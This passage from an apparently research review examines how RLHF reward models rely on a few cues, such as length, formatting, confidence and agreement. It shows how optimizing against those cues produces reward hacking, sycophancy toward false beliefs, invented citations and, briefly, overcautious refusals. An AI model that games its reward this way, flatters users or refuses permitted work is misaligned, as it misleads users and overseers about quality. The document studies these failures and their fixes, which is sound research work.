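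In the smaller version, cutting the number of active features per response from 240 to 48 also lowered accuracy only slightly, from 62.9 to 62.0. This sparsity is within single responses rather than across a dataset, because each response can activate a different 48 features and all 49,000 have their own weights.

Zhang and colleagues named each feature by showing GPT-4o passages that activate it. Some of the names are imprecise. The feature called "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of its example passages is a closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. A developer who read only the name would think the model rewards ethical care, when it may partly reward a polite ending. The evidence that the features affect the score is stronger. When the researchers changed the weight on one safety-related feature, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts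 rose, while other scores hardly moved.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used far less training in *SparseRM*. They ran preferred and rejected responses through a language model and its autoencoder, then picked 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space, so they measured every response along these 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score, leaving the language model unchanged.

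| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions kept nearly all the accuracy of the full activation on these three datasets, which cover safety and truthfulness. But random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones, so almost any compression to a few hundred numbers evidently keeps most of the accuracy. The result is therefore little help in identifying which features matter or in showing that a few of them account for people's preferences. The measurements also aren't sparse, since every response has a value on all 256 directions.

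### Which features preference training changes

Developers can also train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used this approach to see which features the training changes. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained only a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken autoencoder features at one layer. A language model then sorted the features into groups, including "style" (such as list formatting and punctuation) and "alignment" (such as honesty and safety).

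In the nine-billion-parameter model, the add-on raised the share of active features that were style features by 256 percent and lowered the share that were alignment features by 54 percent. The researchers switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model more strongly favors preferred responses.

| Setting | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
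|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the full add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment changes off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style changes off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style changes undid 58 percent of the improvement in the small model and 21 percent in the large one. Switching off the alignment changes undid 1 and 6 percent. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that training uses style as a proxy for quality. But in the large model, more than half of the improvement remained with both groups off, so that part came from features in neither group.

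In a further experiment, the researchers trained new add-ons that could not change style features. The large model still reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before. It had relied on style features when they were available, but it did nearly as well with other features. The small model's loss fell only to 3.90.

These results are also only indirect evidence about human judgment, because the preference labels came from AI feedback. The trained models wrote badly, and the large model's win rate on a test of general instructions fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent. An add-on that damages a model this much may not change the same features as ordinary preference training.

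### Training reward models to ignore spurious cues

Probes can correct a trained reward model, but only for biases that someone has already identified. Two methods from 2026 are designed to stop reward models from learning to rely on spurious cues during training.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the activation into two parts. Their method, CausalRM, computes the score from the "causal" part alone. A second scorer is trained to predict the label from the "non-causal" part, and training adjusts that part to make the second scorer fail. The model must be able to reconstruct the original activation from the two parts together, so it can't simply discard information. Another penalty limits how much information each part holds.

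CausalRM correctly predicted 72.3 percent of labels on HH-RLHF, compared with 70.6 percent for a standard reward model. It averaged 62.3 percent on four other dialogue datasets, compared with 59.7 percent for the standard model. Its gains on math were similar, at 2.2 points on familiar data and 2.6 on unfamiliar data.

The researchers then added a spurious cue to the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones. If they did this independently for each response, a model using only this cue would predict 80 percent of the training labels correctly, which is higher than either method's accuracy on the original test data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of response. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

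The split may not be the main reason for this large difference. The method can't determine from labels alone which predictive features are causes. The second scorer pushes everything that predicts the label out of the non-causal part, so a spurious cue that predicts the label well would tend to end up in the part that sets the score. The limit on information could explain much of the protection, since InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. Yang and colleagues describe the phrase as a form of sycophancy, but it is a fixed opening that doesn't involve agreeing with a mistaken user. Such agreement is a harder problem, which Fein and colleagues could not correct.

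Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits during training. For each pair, simple rules produce versions of the preferred response with less formatting, less wordiness or a more neutral tone, while trying to keep the content. The current reward model scores these versions. The method then calculates a sensitivity s, which is the average change in the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, plus a penalty if the lead disappears. The pair's weight in training becomes

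weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If a response leads by 0.8 with its headings and by 0.3 without them, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much. If the response instead trails by 0.2 without them, s is at least 1 and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, which has a hard section where surface cues are a poor guide. On that section, the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent, which is only chance level, and the eight-billion-parameter model's rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 2.6 and 0.1 points, respectively.

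The timing of the weights mattered. Calculating them once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard section to 38.5 percent, below the uncorrected model's. This is because a model that hasn't yet learned to rely on headings can't be used to identify the pairs that will teach it to.

Like the style adjustments to public rankings, DynaCF can remove part of what raters wanted. Its rules treat formatting as irrelevant to quality, so it gives a pair less weight even if raters preferred one response because its headings made it easier to use.

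### The gap between the model's cues and the raters' cues

All these methods describe the reward model, which may rely on different cues than the raters did. The clearest evidence is Fein and colleagues' comparison of Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, which share a training pipeline but started from different language models. Expanding a correct solution lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the Llama model and 13.9 points for the Qwen model. The Llama model accepted a user's wrong suggestion 31 percent of the time, and the Qwen model did so 24 percent of the time. If both learned from the same labels, the raters' preferences can't explain these differences, and at most one of the models can weight the cues as the raters did.

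A reward model can also learn length as a spurious cue, for example because raters prefer complete answers, which are usually longer. Adding padding to an answer would then raise the model's score, and an attribution method would correctly attribute the increase to length. These results would describe the model accurately but not the raters, who would have rejected the padding.

The number of active features in a reward model can also be misleading, because it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of cues that raters used. The same could be true of the activations that Yao and colleagues counted. SARM has separate negative features for "harmful actions and advice", "instruction for committing illegal action", "violence and crime" and "risk-taking and consequences", but a rater may reject a response simply because it helps with a crime. Other features, such as "ethical considerations",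 seem to mix several cues.

Reward models may respond to some features that people don't use as cues. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with several others. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was especially typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Raters can't perceive this property directly, but it may correlate with a style or level of quality that they can perceive.

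To measure how much a reward model's reliance on a feature differs from its raters', researchers would have to test the same edits on the model and on the people whose labels trained it. If, for example, adding headings to a response raises its win rate among raters from 50 to 53 percent, but the model's scores imply 65 percent, the model relies on headings far more than the raters do. None of these studies made that comparison.

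## What happens when a model is optimized against a reward that rests on few cues

A reward model that relies on a few cues can predict preferences well as long as it scores only the kinds of responses that raters have compared. Optimizing a model against that reward changes the responses the model produces, and any quality that doesn't affect the score can get worse without lowering it. Whether a quality does get worse depends on how it is related to the cues and on how strongly developers optimize.

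### The incomplete-reward theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes an AI system whose reward leaves out some of what people care about. A person's utility rises with each of the world's L attributes, while the reward rises with only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system changes the world gradually until the reward is as high as possible.

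Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would increase the reward, so the process would not have settled. The system lowers omitted attributes only because they take up resources that could raise the reward.

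This doesn't yet show that people end up worse off, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition under which they do, which is roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state. Utility then ends up below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses than the unit before.

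Suppose a response has room for 12 units of effort, shared among completeness, formatting, correctness and directness, with at least 0.1 units for each. Its true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. This is highest when each gets 3 units, at 4 ln 3, or about 4.39. Now suppose the reward counts only completeness and formatting.

| Units for each counted attribute | Units for each omitted attribute | Reward | True value |
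|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 3.55 | −1.06 |

The first step raises the reward by 0.58 and lowers the true value by only 0.24, while the last step raises the reward by 0.33 and lowers the true value by 4.27. Most of the loss therefore comes late, while the reward is still improving. The total loss also depends on the floor, since optimization would stop at a true value of 3.22 with a floor of 1 but continue to −5.63 with a floor of 0.01.

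### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that attributes compete, but some qualities of a response improve together. Correcting a wrong date doesn't make the formatting worse, and a more capable model may do better on everything at once. If the omitted attributes in the example could never fall below half the level of the counted ones, optimization would stop with the counted attributes at 4 units and the omitted ones at 2, for a true value of 4.16.

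Weak optimization can also help. If the response starts with 1.5 units of each counted attribute and 4.5 of each omitted one, its true value is 3.82. Shifting effort toward the counted attributes raises the true value to 4.39 before lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall for a content recommender rewarded for ad revenue and engagement quality but not for content diversity or community well-being.

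Developers usually limit optimization with a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty also limits useful changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), it made responses appropriate again only by keeping the trained model close to the starting model.

A third solution is to keep updating the reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person replaces the reward at regular intervals with one that counts the attributes where extra resources would currently add the most value. They prove that utility then improves as long as those attributes clearly matter more than the rest, the system wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the system can also hold the uncounted attributes fixed, rewards that count only two attributes at a time can lead to the best possible state.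 In the example, a first reward could move effort from correctness to completeness until both have 3 units, and a second could do the same for directness and formatting.

So raters who use few cues in each judgment are not necessarily a problem. If they judge by whatever is currently worst about the responses, and developers keep collecting judgments as the model changes, their feedback can work like this sequence of rewards. But this requires raters to see what has become worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models and their evaluators often adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. For example, a rater who can't tell that a quotation is invented won't start to penalize invented quotations in a later round.

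### Length growth under training

Early evidence from language models concerned length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter models against reward models for three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions labeled by upvotes), and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated labels).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
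| Labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, labelers favored longer responses only slightly, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and training more than doubled the length of responses. To estimate the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared rewards before and after training among responses of similar length. On WebGPT, few responses after training were as short as those before, so the 2 percent estimate is based on few comparable responses. The estimate was 15 percent in a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths before and after training overlapped more.

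The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting responses over those of the starting model 56, 59 and 64 percent of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for ordinary training. The judges may favor length themselves, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48, 57 and 52 percent of the time.

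Training on length alone therefore seems to have improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its outputs with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53 and 51 percent, so length alone was apparently a useful reward as long as the penalty kept it linked to quality.

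Attempts to remove the preference for length had mixed results. On Stack, the researchers balanced the training data so that longer responses no longer won more often. The trained model then wrote shorter responses than the starting model, and the judges preferred its responses to those of a model with ordinary training 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6 percent of labels correctly.

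More recently, training against written checklists produced a pattern like the one in the theorem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90 percent of the reward depended on whether a response contained specified content. During training, the share of these criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share they met of criteria about avoiding errors and other faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses also became longer and made more incorrect claims, although the analysis does not establish that the checklist caused this.

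### How training amplifies agreement

A cue with a small effect on raters' choices can have a large effect on a trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They start from the known solution for ideal training with a KL penalty:

P_trained(y) = P_base(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z.

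Here r(y) is the reward for response y, β is the strength of optimization, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a share p of the starting model's responses agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Write m₁ for the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing responses and m₀ for its average among the correcting ones. Then

change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimization, this condition means that agreeing responses have a higher average reward than other responses. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little effect on agreement if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

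The strongest features that Sharma and colleagues found in the HH-RLHF labels changed a response's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. If agreement adds 0.24 to the reward, and responses that agree are otherwise no different from those that don't, optimization with β = 10 raises the share of responses that agree from 20 to 74 percent. The KL penalty in Singhal and colleagues' standard setup corresponds to β = 25, but real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution.

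Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correcting response gets a reward of 1, while 95 percent of agreeing responses get 0 and the other 5 percent get 3. With β = 1, the share of agreeing responses falls from 20 to 15 percent. With β = 3, it rises to 83 percent, because the few agreeing responses with a reward of 3 now make up most of all responses.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, agreeing responses have the higher average reward when the log-odds that raters choose them over correcting responses are positive on average. Agreeing responses can therefore be favored in most pairs and still have the lower average reward. For example, if raters have a 60 percent chance of choosing the agreeing response in nine pairs and a 1 percent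 chance in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or a challenge. For each question, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the responses, which the study did not control for, so some of the difference in reward may not be due to a preference for agreement.

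The measured gap predicted the effect of optimization. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less on the other questions. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model, but that comparison is weaker evidence for this explanation because reinforcement learning changes many things at once.

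The formula also gives a correction, which is to subtract (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever this quantity is positive. This keeps training from increasing agreement while changing the result as little as possible. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. To use it, developers would need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and optimization could exploit the detector's mistakes too.

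### Penalizing one cue

Correcting a reward for one cue can shift the bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response and repeated each condition four times.

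| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but with a penalty of 8 the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and expressed slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. A test of whether the model abandons correct answers when a user objects showed no reliable change.

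Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization moved from length to confidence. They call this bias substitution, meaning that suppressing one cue makes training rely more on others that correlate with it. This is plausible because hedges and caveats add words, and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model gives lower scores to hedged responses. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers did not test whether more confident responses received higher rewards during training. The length penalty may also have harmed accuracy in some other way. The size of the harm is uncertain too, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent.

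According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues trained three models with a similar length penalty, and the models' win rates still declined late in training. The remaining problem appeared to be overcautious refusals, though Miao and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

### When few cues are harmless

The number of cues in a reward is a poor guide to how safe the reward is to optimize. If someone wants only a valid proof, a single cue is enough, namely whether proof-checking software accepts the proof, while a reward with thirty cues can still omit correctness. Optimizing a few cues is harmless if they are what people want, or if they stay correlated with it after training has changed the responses, and becomes harmful if that correlation breaks.

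Suppose that 95 percent of the citations in a preference dataset are genuine. A reward model that counts citations and one that checks them would then rank nearly all the responses in the same order. Training against the one that counts makes citations more common, and because inventing a source is easier than finding one, citations may soon stop being a sign of accuracy. Training against the one that checks doesn't have this effect, because an invented source gets no reward. Developers can therefore get some idea in advance of whether a cue will remain informative by asking how easily a model could produce it without the quality it usually accompanies. Length, a confident tone and headings are all easy to produce this way.

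The cues raters use affect optimization mainly through what they leave out. A reward model can't learn how much weight to give a cue that never decided a comparison, and a model trained against it can then produce responses that differ in ways raters never had to judge, such as by including invented quotations.

### Why held-out accuracy does not distinguish the cases

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same kinds of responses as its training data. A cue therefore predicts quality as well in the test as it did in training, so the model that counts citations would score almost as well as the one that checks them. In the earlier example with rare high rewards, the reward model ranks the correcting response above the agreeing one in 95 percent of pairs, yet strong optimization against it makes 83 percent of responses agree.

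Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their construction, each response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and a correction removes length. The features are unrelated among the test responses but may be correlated among the starting model's own responses. With features measured in standard deviations,

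change in quality due to the correction = −β × (correlation between length and quality in the starting model's responses).

With β = 1, the correction raises average quality by half a standard deviation if the correlation is −0.5 and lowers it by the same amount if the correlation is 0.5. The test responses, their rewards and their true quality are identical in both cases, so developers can't tell from any score computed from them whether the correction raised or lowered average quality. Adding more test comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

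The proof requires test responses from a source other than the starting model, as in most public benchmarks. If the starting model wrote them, developers could in principle reweight them to predict the trained model's behavior. That prediction becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model very rarely produced.

Lamparth and colleagues also found this problem in a published method that fits a curve to reward and length across all prompts and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length in five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. One model went from slightly favoring longer responses (0.09) to clearly favoring shorter ones (−0.23). When the reward models picked the best of 64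 responses, the method lowered the win rate for two models and raised it for two others, all by less than two points. On math problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

Held-out accuracy is still useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the results of optimizing against it was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate reward models tended to produce better results, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones.

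To tell a harmless reliance on few cues from a harmful one, developers must examine the responses that optimization produces. They need to measure quality with something other than the reward model and track features besides the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported both in enough detail to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects. Best-of-N selection requires no further training, so developers can use it to run this check with fairly little compute, but the check covers only the features they thought to measure.

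## Collecting and modeling feedback so that fewer considerations are lost

Developers who check a trained model for side effects find problems late. They can also try to lose fewer considerations earlier, by changing what they ask raters or how they turn the answers into a reward. Which change helps depends on whether they want the reward to reflect the cues raters use or considerations beyond them.

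### Copying cues or correcting them

Suppose most raters prefer the more confident of two answers about a drug interaction. A reward model should learn to favor confidence if the raters want a clear recommendation, but accuracy if they were rushed and took confidence as a sign of accuracy.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that a representative group of raters settles a question much as a legislature does, even if the designers disagree.

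How designers should treat the drug answers depends on the raters' role. If raters only extend the designers' judgment, designers can overrule any choice they would not have made themselves. If raters give evidence about which answer is right, an answer's confidence should count only to the extent that it correlates with accuracy. If raters have authority, designers have a reason to respect the preference for confidence even if they think it shallow. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on unsafe requests, they in effect gave raters the first role, because they overruled choices the users had probably meant.

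The right quality check for raters can depend on whom they are meant to represent. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, which described its raters as stand-ins for the researchers, tended to turn down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. On a panel meant to represent a divided public, the same filter would remove people who care about something the researchers overlook.

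Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. People with relevant knowledge would judge medical accuracy, a representative sample would judge offensiveness, and the company would decide on tone. A rater who judges only accuracy cannot let good formatting make up for an error. But Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall impression of a text affected the errors they marked, so asking separate questions doesn't fully separate the judgments. Someone also has to decide how much each dimension counts, and Coyne suggests asking again whether designers, evidence or a representative group should settle it.

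### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Raters may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each:

- People with no preference still give an answer because the task requires one. Developers should drop these ratings or give them less weight.
- People construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Developers should improve the questions and interpret the answers with caution.
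- People misread the task or understand its terms differently. Developers should fix the instructions or screen the raters.
- People have a genuine preference, which developers should use, including when it differs from other people's.

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people repeat their own judgments. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to the absence of a preference, 14 to constructed preferences and 4 to mistakes, and judged one preference genuine but unsettled. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

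These shares describe only the inconsistent cases. In 80 percent of all 683 pairs of identical or very similar items where the same person scored both, the scores were less than 15 points apart. A greeting's score may also have depended on the other responses on the screen.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Their scores for two differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

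However, consistency is a doubtful reason to trust the stricter raters. A rater who scores every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, and drawing careful distinctions creates more opportunities for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

When raters construct their preferences as they judge, each judgment is likely to rest on only a few cues. For example, a rater who cares about both evasiveness and balance may notice only evasiveness on Monday and only balance on Tuesday. A developer can learn something about both cues by collecting several judgments from this rater, but would lose that information by discarding the rater as unreliable.

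### Asking raters which features mattered

An ordinary label doesn't record why a rater chose one option over the other. Peng and colleagues therefore also ask raters which option is better on each feature, and have them describe in their own words which features were important.

The description lets them create extra training data. Suppose each option has two features, and a rater prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature. The method assumes the second feature made no difference, so it swaps the two values of that feature and adds a new pair, (0, 2) against (10, 1), with the first option still preferred. Any nonzero weight on the second feature would make one of these choices more probable and the other less probable, and the two choices together fit best when that weight is zero. If two options differ on six features and the rater mentions one, the method can swap one or more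 of the other five in 31 ways, so a single answer yields 32 comparisons, including the original.

Peng and colleagues first simulated users who chose between mushrooms with six features. The true reward depended on one, three or all six of them. In each case, a learner that used both kinds of extra answer needed the fewest comparisons, and its advantage was larger when fewer features mattered. The simulated users were never wrong about which features were relevant. A second test, on booking flights with eight features, used descriptions that real people had written, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. The method again needed fewer comparisons than the standard approach.

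They also ran a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Participants who described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, and they took no longer. Those who compared the mushrooms feature by feature, without writing a description, took longer and found it harder to express their preferences. This is odd, because the people who wrote descriptions also had to compare features. With such small groups, the result may be due to chance.

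The study also gave participants a formula for tastiness and asked them to apply it, so it shows that people can report a rule they have just learned, which is easier than knowing what drove their own choice. If a rater is swayed by length but mentions only accuracy, the swaps will teach the reward model to ignore length. This helps if the rater was using length as a shortcut, but it loses a consideration if the rater valued the detail in longer responses. Swapping is also hard with text, as Peng and colleagues point out, because nobody can exchange the toxicity of two responses without changing anything else.

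The swaps assume only judgment-level sparsity, meaning that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant to that pair and those values. Peng and colleagues chose this over the stronger assumption that the feature is irrelevant everywhere. But the fitted reward has one fixed weight per feature, and the largest savings came when most weights were zero, which is dataset-level sparsity. If raters judge some flights by price and others by the number of stops, the fitted weights may be a compromise that describes neither kind of judgment.

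### Teaching raters the rule that the learner assumes

Developers can also try to make raters fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to move people toward one of two rules for comparing stretches of a route. One rule favors the stretch that collects more reward, and the other favors the stretch with better decisions. Knox and colleagues had compared the same rules earlier in a similar simulated grid world.

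| Intervention | Target rule | People with intervention / without | Did choices move toward the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each stretch's score under the rule | Collected reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Better decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the rule | Collected reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| | Better decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
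| Train people, then switch to a new game | Collected reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Better decisions | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Collected reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Better decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the scores requires knowing the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Training is more practical, but training in the second rule did not carry over to a new game. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the quality of decisions had tired them. Untrained people were also already fairly close to this rule, which left less room for improvement. The last column is weaker evidence than the rest because it comes from comparing learning curves without a statistical test.

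Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to promote a third rule instead moved people significantly toward the rule of preferring the path that reflected better decisions.

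Most chatbot training uses single responses, for which the differences between these rules largely disappear. A closer equivalent would be to train raters to weigh every quality, to suit an additive reward model, or to follow a strict order of priority, to suit a learner like that of Hüyük and colleagues. The experiments tested neither kind of training. Their participants had learned what everything in the game was worth, so the researchers could check whether training helped people express those values. Developers working with real preferences would find it much harder to tell whether training had changed how raters express their values or the values themselves.

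This approach doesn't assume either kind of sparsity, but it can create sparsity at the judgment level, because raters who learn to decide on correctness first will use fewer cues than before.

### Giving less weight to judgments that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the raters alone and reduce the influence of choices that look biased. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number, β:

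P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

With a high β, raters nearly always choose the response with the higher score, and with β = 0 they choose at random. Developers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for a choice with D = 0.8. If the reward model scores the two responses in each pair equally, training on the first choice changes the scores about 20 times as much as training on the second. The judge evaluates the response the rater chose, so a rater who is not fooled by a misleading question keeps nearly full weight.

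The main test used multiple-choice questions that trigger 29 kinds of bias. In one example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers generated the labels without raters and made them favor the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a language model against it. The language model answered 67.6 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4 percent before training and about 1.7 percent after training with a fixed β.

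The comparison with a fixed β shows how completely ordinary training can adopt a consistent error in the labels. But because most of the labels were wrong, the improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognized each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognized more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most. The researchers also improved the judge's accuracy by using 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the kinds it consistently got backwards, then reversing its verdicts on them.

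Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system decide which human preferences to discount risks paternalism. They reply that they do this only where psychologists have long documented irrational choices. This defense is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, such as the one about Linda, but weaker for open-ended requests, where the system might treat a preference for longer answers as a bias when the raters wanted the detail.

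Like rater training, this method assumes neither kind of sparsity, but it does assume that a judge can recognize a bad reason from a single comparison. Lowering a judgment's weight also cannot supply a cue that the rater missed.

### Rewards built from written criteria

Developers can instead write down the criteria for judging responses and learn only how much weight to give each one. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They used a language model to turn it into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty or gives overly harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments.

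The weights came from AI feedback. For each prompt, a language model scored several candidate responses on every criterion. Separately, it read the constitution, picked the response that fit best, removed it, and repeated this until it had ranked them all. The reward r is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, and the probability of picking response y from those that remain is

P(y) = e^r(y) / (sum of e^r over the remaining responses).

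This is the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when two responses remain. Fitting it means choosing the weights that make the observed rankings most probable.

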